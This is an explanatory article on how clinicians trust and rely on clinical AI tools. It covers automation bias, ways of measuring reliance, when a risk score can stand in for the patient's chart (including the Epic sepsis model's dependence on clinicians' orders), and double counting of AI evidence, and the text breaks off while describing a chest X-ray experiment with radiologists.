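# Trust in clinical AI and the risk of treating its output as a summary of the patient's data

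## What does it mean to trust a clinical AI tool to the right degree?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician or patient information or advice about a particular patient's care. Older systems follow rules that people wrote, such as showing an alert when a doctor orders aspirin for a patient who takes a blood thinner. AI systems learn their rules from data, often many thousands of past scans or records, which makes these systems far harder to inspect.

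The output usually takes one of four forms. A label sorts the case into a category, such as fracture or no fracture. A probability expresses how likely something is, such as a 30% chance that the patient will develop sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection. An explanation accompanies another output and should show what that output is based on. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, for example, the people reading images got a yes-or-no answer and a heat map, a coloured overlay on the regions that counted most towards that answer. A written summary condenses the patient's record into a few paragraphs and is now usually written by a large language model (LLM), an AI model that produces text. The software computes all four from the patient's data, but that does not settle when one of them can stand in for the data.

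Researchers have studied the four very unevenly. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of health professionals using AI advice. Three of the studies used an LLM, and the tools in the rest gave probabilities or yes-or-no answers. Most of the evidence on trust in clinical AI therefore concerns tools that output labels or numbers.

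The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes the clinician's new role as a reviewer who accepts, rejects or revises outputs such as a flagged scan, a sepsis warning or a drafted message to a patient. Reviewers have to decide many times a day how much to check an output. There is little point in having reviewers who check nothing, but redoing everything from scratch loses the time the tool was supposed to save.

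### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

Most of the vocabulary comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, which developed around cockpits and control rooms. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose definitions later writers still use, opens with two opposite kinds of failure. After an automated navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Parasuraman and Riley had named the first kind of failure misuse and the second disuse in 1997.

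Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine or another person will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you stand to lose something. In the clinic, trust is a person's belief about how far they can depend on a tool. Reliance is what the person does with the output, mainly whether they follow it. Reliance also depends on other things. A nurse may trust a tool but have no time to open it. A junior doctor working at four in the morning may follow a tool she doubts because she has even less confidence in her own judgment.

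Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust and the tool's actual reliability. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the tool's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. They also describe resolution, which is how finely a person's trust changes with the tool's capability. Suppose a radiologist knows that a tool is right about 80% of the time and gives every answer the same 80% trust. Her trust is right on average, but it is too low for clean images, where the tool hardly ever fails, and too high for blurred ones, where it fails half the time. She therefore can't use it to decide which individual answers to rely on. A useful definition of calibrated trust has to cover individual cases as well as the average.

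The corresponding errors in behaviour are over-reliance (following wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). Automation bias is a related and older idea, which researchers first described in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. The usual definition, from Mosier and colleagues and quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, is that people use the machine's cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This leads to errors of commission, in which someone acts on a wrong prompt, and errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. Errors of omission are easy to forget because no bad advice appears on the screen. Yet in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants whose software failed to raise an alert missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than participants who had no software.

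*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a review focused on healthcare, warns that researchers who report an overall benefit from decision support often miss the new errors it introduces. AHRQ distinguishes automation bias from automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine poorly, especially when it is very reliable. Better tools may not solve this problem, because people get less practice looking for errors as errors become rarer.

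People can also show algorithm aversion, the tendency to use advice from humans more than advice from an AI. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) contrasts this with algorithm appreciation, the reverse tendency, which researchers have observed in other contexts. Clinicians can show aversion too. In two of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, participants with a poor opinion of AI accepted advice more often when the researchers told them that a human had given it.

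### A calibrated model and a calibrated clinician

The word "calibrated" has a second meaning in this field, and the two are easy to confuse. Statisticians call a model calibrated when its probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. For example, about 30% of the patients to whom it assigns a 30% risk of a disease should turn out to have it, and the match should also hold at 10% and at 70%. Researchers can check this from records alone, without involving clinicians.

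Trust calibration is a property of the person using the model, and it can be good when the model's own calibration is poor, or the reverse. A doctor may read a perfectly calibrated 30% as "unlikely" and send everyone with that score home, though three in ten of them are ill. Another doctor may work with a badly overconfident model and have learned that its "90%" means about 60% on her ward. In experiments, researchers can choose the model's calibration but have to measure the person's. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) gave some participants a calibrated AI that was right 71% of the time and others an overconfident one that was right 64% of the time, and counted how often people wrongly followed or wrongly refused the advice.

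Calibration alone does not make a model useful, either. If 30% of the patients on a ward have the disease, a model that gives every patient a 30% probability is perfectly calibrated but useless. Like the radiologist's uniform 80%, its estimate does not distinguish one patient from another.

### A hundred yes-or-no cases

Suppose a tool answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows a blood clot in the lung, and that it is right in 80 cases out of 100. The clinician sees each answer and either follows or overrides it. With only two possible answers, overriding a wrong one always produces the right one. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, reduce the outcome to a sum:

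final accuracy = right advice followed + wrong advice overridden

Clinician A follows 95% of the tool's correct advice and 90% of its wrong advice. Clinician B follows 90% of the correct advice and 40% of the wrong advice.

| Out of 100 cases | Clinician A | Clinician B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 76 | 72 |
| Right advice overridden | 4 | 8 |
| Wrong advice followed | 18 | 8 |
| Wrong advice overridden | 2 | 12 |
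| All advice followed | 94 | 80 |
| Final answers right | 78 | 84 |

The tool alone would have got 80 cases right. Clinician A's overrides correct two of the tool's errors but change four right answers to wrong ones, so the total falls slightly to 78. Clinician B's overrides correct twelve errors and introduce eight, which raises the total to 84.

Telling right advice from wrong matters more than how often a clinician follows it, so B's lower trust in the tool does not explain B's higher score. A third clinician who also follows the advice 80 times in 100, but picks those 80 at random, would on average follow 64 pieces of right advice and override 4 pieces of wrong advice. That makes 68 right answers, 16 fewer than B. In principle, a clinician who follows 80 answers out of 100 can score anywhere from 60 to 100, depending on which 80. Changing only how often the clinician follows the advice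 has a much smaller effect. If the third clinician never overrode the tool, the score would rise only from 68 to 80.

The same thing happens with real participants. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes an experiment in which some of the AI's recommendations came with a predicted outcome. When people saw the prediction, they followed more of the right recommendations, but also more of the wrong ones. The two effects cancelled out and accuracy hardly changed, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed both.

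B's scepticism helps with this mediocre tool but can do harm with a good one. If the tool were right 95 times in 100 and B's two percentages stayed the same, B would score between 88 and 89, well below the tool alone, because there would be only five wrong answers to catch and 95 right ones that B might wrongly reject. A real clinician might adapt, given time and some way of finding out how good the tool is.

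The example simplifies two things that matter in medicine. Most diagnoses have more than two possible answers, so a clinician who rejects a wrong one must still find the right one. Accuracy also gives equal weight to a missed clot and a false alarm, though patients would not consider them equally bad.

Clinician A's results also show a contradiction in the ordinary definition of over-reliance. A does worse than the tool alone, which suggests that A should have followed it more, but 18 of A's 22 errors come from following wrong advice, which suggests that A should have followed it less. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point to the same puzzle in published experiments. They compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and split the shortfall into two losses. Reliance loss comes from siding with the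 AI too often or too seldom overall. Discrimination loss comes from siding with it in the wrong cases, and they measure it against an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI as often as the person does but always picks the best cases for it. They measure both losses in payoff, so a mistaken choice adds little to the loss when the person and the AI were about equally likely to be right.

This distinction matters because the remedies differ. Someone who misjudges the tool's overall accuracy may only need to be told the figure, but a person who knows the figure and still can't tell correct answers from wrong ones needs better information about the case, or a reason to examine it more closely.

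### How researchers count reliance

Agreement, or how often the clinician's final answer matches the AI's, is the easiest thing to count, and it was the most common measure of clinicians' decisions in the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed. But it is a poor measure of reliance, because a doctor who agrees with the AI about a clot might have diagnosed it anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that measuring reliance requires the person's decision without the AI's influence as a baseline.

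Most experimenters therefore record the participant's answer both before and after showing the AI's. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this procedure in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. It lets researchers calculate the switch rate, which is the share of answers that people change after seeing the advice. It also gives two finer measures. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch when they began wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their answer when they began right and the AI was wrong. For a quantity such as a drug dose, researchers use the weight of advice, which is the fraction of the distance from the person's first answer to the AI's that the person moves. A doctor who starts at 10 mg, sees a recommendation of 20 mg and settles on 15 mg has given the advice a weight of one half.

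Over-reliance rates from different papers are not always comparable. About half of the studies in that review count a person as over-relying whenever their final answer matches the AI's wrong one, even if they already had that answer before seeing the AI's. About half separate out cases in which the person gave up a right answer. The first count is always at least as high as the second, and both can be called "over-reliance". In 20 of the 22 studies, the participants were lay people.

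When people are asked for an answer both before and after seeing the AI's output, they may stick to their first answer because they have committed to it. Schoeffer and colleagues also object that much real work has no independent first answer, since the AI's output is there from the start. Treatment decisions add another difficulty because people can follow advice in part. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), participants chose a combination of fluid volume and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, from a two-dimensional grid. They could choose a plan the AI had mentioned, a plan one step away from it, or something else. How closely they followed the AI did not differ significantly between good and poor advice, so they were not telling the two apart very well. But when the advice was poor, those who chose a neighbouring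 plan reached the best treatment far more often than those who chose a more distant one. Counting only whether people accepted or rejected the advice would have missed this difference.

### Why trust ratings and behaviour come apart

Researchers mostly measure trust by asking people about it. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found that 57 of 140 studies measured trust. Of these, 41 used self-reports such as questionnaires, 17 looked at behaviour, and 6 compared people's trust with whether the AI was right. Strong and colleagues conclude that we cannot tell from the literature how much stated trust differs from observed reliance, or even which is usually greater.

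Research on automation has found a gap between trust and reliance often enough that one group, cited in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, coined the phrase "trust reliance paradox". In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, the experimenters gradually made an aid better for one group and worse for another. Both groups adjusted their use of its advice accordingly, but the trust they reported did not change. *Transparent systems, opaque results* offers one mechanism. When a task gets harder, the machine makes more visible errors and people trust it less. But they also find the task harder themselves, so they may depend on the machine more, hanging on to what Wickens and Dixon called a "concrete life preserver".

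*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), a small pilot study, recruited 59 registered nurses and 9 physicians through a paid online panel. Each participant reviewed 21 short fictional cases, each with an AI diagnosis and recommendation. The AI output was right in 10 cases and deliberately wrong in 11. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it, how transparent they found it and how likely they were to act on it, before learning whether it was right.

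Participants rated wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than correct ones, but still accepted half of them (374 of 748). They also rejected about one in six correct recommendations (112 of 680). The first four recommendations were correct and the fifth was wrong. In one of the two series of cases, average trust fell from 5.4 to 3.6 at the fifth recommendation, before anyone had told participants that something was wrong. Even so, 16 of the 34 participants accepted it.

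This result is easy to overstate. In the statistical model's reference group, the average ratings come to roughly 4.8 for right advice and 4.0 for wrong advice, on a scale whose midpoint is 4. So participants were, on the whole, lukewarm about the wrong advice rather than distrustful of it. Even lukewarm participants had to press either "accept" or "reject", and half the time they pressed "accept". As Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge, averages also can't show that the same person doubted a recommendation and then accepted it.

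The exact rates should also be read with caution. In one series, which had a 45-second limit, 50 answers went unrecorded and the researchers counted them as rejections. Excluding them raises acceptance of wrong advice to 52% and lowers rejection of right advice to 13%. Nurses do not usually make such diagnoses alone, GPT-4 drafted the cases using a 2010 textbook as its reference, and the tool was right less than half the time, so a hospital would be unlikely to buy it. Choudhury and colleagues themselves cite an experiment by Küper and colleagues in which 223 dermatologists relied fairly little on AI advice overall. The pilot does show that a drop in average trust does not guarantee that people will refuse the advice, so a hospital cannot tell how its staff use the tool just by surveying their trust in it.

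It is hard to say how often this happens in practice, because few studies measure performance, attitudes and decisions together. Of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review, 33 measured performance with the AI, 20 measured attitudes, 18 measured decisions, and only 5 measured all three. When a study reports only that accuracy went up, one cannot tell whether clinicians caught more of the AI's errors or simply followed a good tool more often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) separated the two in a study of 240 people judging the prices of used cars. Participants followed the AI more when they could see that its assessment of the photographs agreed with its assessment of the specifications. But the AI was correct in 75% of cases whether or not the two assessments agreed, and participants got no better at spotting its errors. When a tool is right that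 often, following it more will tend to raise accuracy even if people catch no more of its errors.

Jackson and colleagues argue that researchers should stop trying to raise trust and aim for "appropriate trust", which matches how much the tool can add to a particular clinician's performance. By that standard, they find some encouraging differences between groups. Experienced clinicians, who usually have the least to gain from AI, tended to trust it less than their juniors did, and in about half of the relevant studies they followed it less. The results on individual cases are worse, because clinicians often could not reliably tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Whether they would learn to with practice is mostly unknown, because only two of the 45 studies took place in real care, only one followed clinicians' use of a tool over time, and none gave clinicians feedback on their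 performance. Choudhury and colleagues gave feedback after every case, and their participants still accepted half of the wrong advice.

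## When can an AI output stand in for the patient's data?

A clinician who acts on a risk score without opening the chart assumes, sometimes correctly, that the chart contains nothing else relevant to the decision. Statisticians have a precise condition for when a summary can replace the data behind it, and they call a summary that meets this condition a sufficient statistic.

Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times to find out how biased it is. All they need from the list of results is the number of heads. Any two lists with 62 heads point to the same bias, whatever order the heads came in, so the count is sufficient for that question. But if someone might have swapped the coin halfway through, the order matters, and the count doesn't record it. So a summary is sufficient only for a particular question and under particular assumptions about where the data came from.

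### Three conditions

Let Y be 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and let X be everything that anyone could currently know about the patient. The correct probability of disease, P(Y=1 | X), is a sufficient statistic for Y, meaning that once it is known, X gives no further information about whether the patient has the disease. For example, patients whose correct probability is 30% may have very different charts, but rereading the charts cannot show which of them have the disease, because each chart, read perfectly, gives the same 30%.

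The right probability is also enough for some decisions. If leaving an ill patient untreated does harm m and treating a healthy one does harm c, treatment is the better choice when P(Y=1 | X) × m is larger than P(Y=0 | X) × c. The chart affects this comparison only through the probability, so a doctor who had the right probability would make the same choice without reading the chart.

A real tool computes its own number, q, from a narrower set of inputs, X_AI. For q to replace the chart, three things must hold:

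1. The model saw everything relevant, so that P(Y=1 | X_AI) = P(Y=1 | X).
2. The model used its inputs correctly, so that q = P(Y=1 | X_AI).
3. The decision depends on Y, and on nothing else in the chart.

Sufficiency is a much stricter standard than calibration. For a score of 30% to be sufficient, the probability of the outcome must still be 30% after you read the chart of any patient with that score. A model that gives everyone on a ward the same 30% can be calibrated, but it fails this test.

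A label such as "no clot" gives even less information than a probability, because the software has already applied a threshold. The label could mean a 2% or a 20% chance of a clot, and a doctor might want another scan at 20% but not at 2%. Even a written summary with no errors may lack the information needed to answer questions its reader has not thought of yet.

Even a perfect probability can go out of date, and the number alone may not be enough to update it. A normal temperature is reassuring, unless the chart shows that the patient took paracetamol an hour ago. Someone who kept only the probability, say 30%, cannot correct for the paracetamol because they don't have the temperature reading.

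### How each condition fails in care

The first condition fails whenever the clinician can see something missing from the software's input, such as grey skin or sudden confusion. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason to pair physicians with AI, since physicians may know things that structured health records do not capture.

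Inputs can also be missing, wrong or old. The best-studied example is the sepsis model sold by Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, which recalculates a score from 0 to 100 for every patient several times an hour. Epic advises hospitals to disregard the second version's scores during a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) found that between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases at four US health systems met the definition of sepsis in that first hour without a blood count, and so had no usable score beforehand. Missing data can also be harder to notice. At the hospitals in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026), the software treated a blank oxygen field as "room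 air". If a nurse had not yet recorded that a patient was on oxygen, the model would have treated the patient as healthier than they were.

The second condition often fails when a model is used on new patients. AHRQ gives the example of a sepsis model whose training cases came mostly from intensive care. The model may learn that intensive care means high risk, and then underestimate the risk of patients with the same symptoms on a general ward. The relationship between a risk factor and a disease can even reverse. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, simulated a population in which age raises the risk of kidney disease, and trained a model only on people in hospital. Because old age and kidney disease both put people in hospital, the younger patients there were more likely to have kidney disease, and the model learned that age lowers the risk, which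 was true only among the hospital's patients.

The same score can mean different things at different hospitals. Wong and colleagues calculated the alert threshold at which the second Epic model would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each of four sites. It was 14 at the University of Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth and 37 at Emory. With these thresholds, a score of 30 would trigger an alert at the first two sites but not at the other two. All four had tuned the model on their own patients, which may explain some of the variation. Dutta and colleagues also note that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk.

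The third condition fails when the model predicts a stand-in for what the clinician wants to know. No single test settles whether a patient has sepsis, so researchers use definitions that a computer can apply to records. Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions for 198,494 hospital visits against three such definitions. The model's AUROC was 0.94 under the definition that counted 1.2% of visits as sepsis, 0.85 under the one that counted 2.0%, and 0.89 under the one that counted 2.9%. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Epic's model trains on a definition called Sepsis-3, which requires that someone ordered a culture and antibiotics, so, as Wong and colleagues point out, it never counts sepsis that nobody treated.

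An accurate prediction of the right disease may still not tell a doctor which treatment to choose. That choice depends on what will happen with and without the treatment, while most models predict outcomes under the care that similar patients happened to get. In the same simulation by Carriero and colleagues, diabetes caused kidney disease and also led doctors to prescribe insulin, but the model had no record of who had diabetes, so insulin became its strongest predictor. The model was well calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.80, yet taking patients off insulin to lower their predicted risk would have harmed them.

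### Scores that echo the clinician's suspicion

Some inputs describe what clinicians have done rather than the state of the patient's body. A doctor who suspects a heart attack orders a troponin test, and the order goes into the record before the result does. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) asked how well a model could predict patients' risk from such inputs alone. They used billing records from 42.9 million admissions to 973 US hospitals. The records listed the tests, drugs and procedures each patient had on the first day, but not test results or vital signs.

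A model that did not use the full record predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.95 for a published model that did. The AUROCs were 0.82 and 0.86 for long stays, and 0.71 and 0.77 for readmission within 30 days. *Predicting Adverse Outcomes for Febrile Patients in the Emergency Department* reports a similar finding on a smaller scale. Its model could predict how feverish patients would fare from which tests doctors had ordered, without the results.

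The comparison is loose because the full-record model came from two hospitals and covered different patients. Two models can also reach similar scores in different ways, so the result does not prove that full-record models rely on orders. It does show that a high score is no evidence that a model has detected anything the doctor missed. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe how this could mislead a doctor. The doctor orders a test for a dangerous condition, gets a normal result, and rules the condition out. The model still rates the patient as high risk because the test was ordered, and the doctor starts looking for a danger that the model inferred from the doctor's own earlier worry.

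Researchers can test whether this happens with a real product by discarding every prediction made after the clinician began to act. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) did this for the first version of Epic's model, using 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of which involved sepsis.

| Predictions included | AUROC |
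|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only those before a blood culture order | 0.53 |
| Only those before any order for cultures, lactate, antibiotics or fluids | 0.47 |

Doctors order a blood culture when they suspect a serious infection. By then they already suspect sepsis, so a warning is unlikely to change much, as the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) explains. Before doctors placed any of the four kinds of order, the AI tool predicted sepsis no better than guessing. At the hospital's alert threshold, it flagged one in five of the patients who went on to develop sepsis, and 95% of the patients it flagged did not develop it.

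Besides echoed suspicion, the drop could arise because less data is available for earlier predictions. A typical sepsis patient had 22 orders on record when treatment began and 79 by the time they met the definition. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. So the simple model showed more than half of Epic's fall between those two points without using orders. Some of the rest probably reflects Epic's use of clinicians' actions, which in the first version included giving antibiotics.

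The second version, released in 2022, performs much better. Across 227,091 hospital visits, Wong and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the definition of sepsis, and 0.80 to 0.90 before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The alerts were live during the study, so they could have prompted the orders that then counted as sepsis. But sepsis rates stayed the same after the hospitals switched versions, which makes a large effect unlikely.

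Dutta and colleagues ran the second version without showing clinicians its scores. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, its performance did not drop when they kept only predictions made before cultures or antibiotics. When they kept only predictions made before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Another measure, which tends to rise when more of the tested patients have sepsis, rose from 0.24 to 0.38, so the restriction may also have changed which patients they were comparing. The original fault seems largely gone from the new version, though perhaps not entirely. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version as of August 2025.

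A high AUROC for the new version can still give the wrong impression of any single score. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, analysed 31,951 hospital stays in two ways. The usual way takes only the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis or, for patients without sepsis, from the whole stay. This gave an AUROC of 0.86. When they tested, hour by hour, whether the latest scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62. There were 6 false alerts for every true one under the first method and 24 under the second.

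A doctor has to decide without knowing whether the current score will be the highest of the stay, so the hourly analysis is closer to the doctor's situation. The 0.62 may be unusually low because Tuttle and colleagues tested the model without tuning it to local patients. Dutta and colleagues, whose hospitals had trained the model on their own records, got 0.84 for the same eight-hour window.

### Substitution and double counting

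When an output is not sufficient, a clinician can make two opposite mistakes. One is substitution, which is using the output in place of the source data as if it contained everything relevant in them. The other is double counting, which is treating the output as independent evidence when the software computed it from data the clinician has already weighed.

The difference is easiest to see in odds. Suppose that one patient in ten with a certain complaint has a disease, so the odds before any tests are 1 to 9. There are three pieces of evidence:

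- a laboratory result, which both the clinician and the AI have, multiplies the odds by 6
- a bedside finding, which only the clinician has, multiplies them by 3
- a pattern in an image, which only the AI has detected, multiplies them by 2

This example assumes that the three findings are independent given disease status. Among people with the disease, one finding does not change the chance of another, and the same is true among people without it. The factors can therefore be multiplied. Using each finding once gives 6 × 3 × 2 = 36, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into 36 to 9, or 4 to 1, so the correct probability of disease is 80%.

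The AI has the laboratory result and the image, so it multiplies the odds by 12 and reports 12 to 9, or 57%, which is correct for that evidence. A clinician who substitutes this output for the patient's data adopts the 57% and loses the bedside finding. A clinician who double counts starts from her own odds of 18 to 9, which already include the laboratory result and the bedside finding, and multiplies them by the AI's full 12. She counts the laboratory result twice and gets 24 to 1, or 96%.

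Suppose the bedside finding instead divides the odds by 6. The correct probability falls to 18%, but the AI's output stays at 57% because its inputs have not changed.

| | Bedside finding multiplies the odds by 3 | Bedside finding divides the odds by 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Each piece of evidence used once | 80% | 18% |
| Clinician without the AI | 67% | 10% |
| Substitution | 57% | 57% |
| Double counting | 96% | 57% |

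In the second column, both mistakes lead to 57%. The clinician who substitutes has left out the bedside finding, while the one who double counts has used it but cancelled its effect by counting the laboratory result a second time. An observer could not tell from the final answer alone which mistake had occurred. In both columns, either mistake leaves the clinician further from the truth than she would have been without the AI, even though the AI made no error and its output contained useful information.

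The correct calculation is simple. The clinician can start from the AI's odds of 4 to 3 and multiply by 3 for the bedside finding, the only evidence the AI lacked, which gives 4 to 1. But she has to know which data the AI used, and few tools make this clear. She also has to judge whether her finding is independent of the AI's inputs. Fever and a high white cell count, for example, tend to occur together whatever their cause, so multiplying by the factors for both would overstate the evidence.

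When two colleagues have read the same laboratory report, their agreement proves less than it seems to because their opinions aren't independent. Double counting has the same problem, though it can feel like good practice because it resembles getting a second opinion. The problem is worse when the score responds to a doctor's orders. For example, a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a culture, which raises the score. If she takes the higher score as confirmation, she is partly counting her own suspicion twice.

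### When does an AI help, and when does it do harm?

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, built a general model of this problem. Let H be what the clinician knows and A the AI's output. The value of a signal, v(A), is how much it would reduce the expected harm from wrong decisions if someone used it perfectly and had no other information about the patient. Tests of an AI on its own measure something close to this. For a clinician who already knows H, the relevant quantity is the marginal value:

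v(A|H) = v(A,H) − v(H)

The value an AI output adds for a clinician is the value of having both the output and the information the clinician already had, minus the value of that information alone. This can be far smaller than v(A), the value of the output by itself. An AI that reads an X-ray may be valuable to a novice but add almost nothing for an expert who reads the same X-ray.

A doctor's opinion and an AI's output can be worth far more together than the sum of their separate values. Amin and colleagues consider a disease that affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI who each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient and the other's opinion is unknown, the probability of disease is 6.5%. If both flag the patient, and their evidence is independent, it is 83.1%. If treatment is justified only above, for example, 50%, one flag alone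 would not change the decision to withhold treatment, but both together would.

All this assumes perfect use. For people as they are, Amin and colleagues prove that

actual benefit of the AI = v(A|H) − behavioural penalty

The behavioural penalty measures how far the person's decisions fall short, on average, of the best ones possible with both sources. When the penalty exceeds the marginal value, the person would do better without the AI. The formula covers any kind of misuse, including substitution, which leaves the clinician exactly as accurate as the AI alone.

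To work out when harm occurs, Amin and colleagues assume that the clinician double counts, treating the AI's output as independent of her own information. They chose this mistake partly because of an experiment with radiologists. They model the world as a large pool of small clues, some of which the clinician has and some of which the AI has. Information overlap, written λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the clinician already has. In the odds example, the AI has two clues and the clinician has one of them, so by a simple count the overlap is one half.

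The clinician is estimating a quantity, and the harm is the squared error of the estimate. Precision, written τ, is one divided by the variance of the noise in a source, so a higher τ means a more reliable source. Let τ₀ stand for what everyone knows in advance, τ_H for the clinician and τ_A for the AI, and let T be the sum of all three. The expected errors are then:

- clinician alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_H)
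- AI alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_A)
- clinician who double counts: 1 / T + 2λτ_A / T²

The first part of the last line, 1 / T, is the error she would have if the two sources were independent. The second part is the error added by their overlap, which is zero when λ is zero.

Comparing the three errors shows who should decide. If less than half of the AI's information is old news to the clinician, any AI helps her, however weak. If more than half is, a weak AI does harm, and it starts to help only once τ_A exceeds (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1). Above a still higher overlap, the clinician with the AI is never the best of the three. Setting τ₀ and τ_H to 1 puts that last limit at 75%, and the formulas then give these results:

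| Overlap | Clinician alone is best | Clinician with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | never | τ_A below 1.55 | τ_A above 1.55 |
| Two thirds | τ_A below 0.67 | τ_A from 0.67 to 1.11 | τ_A above 1.11 |
| 85% | τ_A below 1 | never | τ_A above 1 |

When the overlap is two thirds, an AI half as precise as the clinician makes her judgments slightly worse, while an equally precise AI improves them. If the AI is somewhat more precise than she is, it performs best without her input.

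Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is inevitable as AI improves, if people do not get better at using it. This follows only if the AI can keep gaining information. In their model, the AI can use only the clues accessible to it, and if too many of the important ones are available only at the bedside, it may not reach the point at which it should decide alone. The conclusion also depends entirely on the clinician making a mistake when she combines the two sources. If she combined them perfectly, she would never do worse with the AI than without it, and the AI alone would never outperform her.

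The results depend on several other assumptions. The formula for the actual benefit holds only for a particular family of error measures, which includes squared error but not the simple count of right and wrong diagnoses, and only if the clinician uses her own information perfectly until she gets the AI's output. The thresholds also require that the clues have bell-shaped noise and are independent given the truth, that none of them is much stronger than the rest, and that the clinician knows exactly how reliable she and the AI are. Overlap stays roughly constant as the AI improves only if the AI picks up new clues at random from a fixed pool. The last assumption is that the clinician never learns from experience.

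Real clinicians violate most of these assumptions, especially the assumption that they know how reliable the AI is. Some clinicians also give good advice too little weight, which the model leaves out. A hospital therefore could not apply the cut-off of one half. The more general point does not depend on that cut-off. An accurate AI can make decisions worse if it mostly repeats what the clinician already knows and she mistakes the repetition for confirmation.

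Hospitals could measure an AI's marginal value from their own records, using a method that Guo and colleagues propose. It relies on the idea that any information a person uses should show up in their decisions. Analysts train one model to predict outcomes from clinicians' decisions alone and another to predict them from those decisions plus the AI's output. They then compare how good the best choices based on each model would be, and the difference estimates how much the AI could add. In a crowdsourced experiment by Guo and colleagues, people improved more with an AI that could add more by this measure.

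The same calculation can also measure what the clinicians' decisions add to the AI's output. If they add something, the output is not sufficient, and the clinicians know or notice something that it lacks. Even if they add nothing, the output may still be insufficient, because the chart can contain evidence that neither the clinicians nor the AI used.

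## How does seeing an AI's answer change a clinician's judgement?

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment to measure how far 227 professional radiologists fell short of using an AI's output perfectly. They wanted to know whether hospitals should use an accurate AI to help radiologists or to replace them for some cases.

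### Chest X-rays with and without AI

The radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients at Stanford. Depending on the experimental condition, they saw the X-ray alone or with the AI's predictions, the clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or both. They used a slider to give the probability of each finding, then said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The radiologists knew that the AI had only the X-rays and so lacked the contextual information in the clinical history.

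The AI was CheXpert, an academic algorithm from 2019 that resembles later commercial products. Its developers trained it on about 224,000 chest X-rays to give a probability for each of several findings. The main results cover two broad findings, airspace opacity and cardiomediastinal abnormality. Airspace opacity is a cloudy area in the lung, which may be fluid, pus or blood. A cardiomediastinal abnormality is a problem with the heart or the central part of the chest around it.

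Most of these findings have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues compared each reading with the averaged opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, who saw both the X-ray and the history. "Accuracy" here means closeness to that panel's opinion, which could be wrong. The main results held when the researchers kept only the cases where the panel's opinion was clear.

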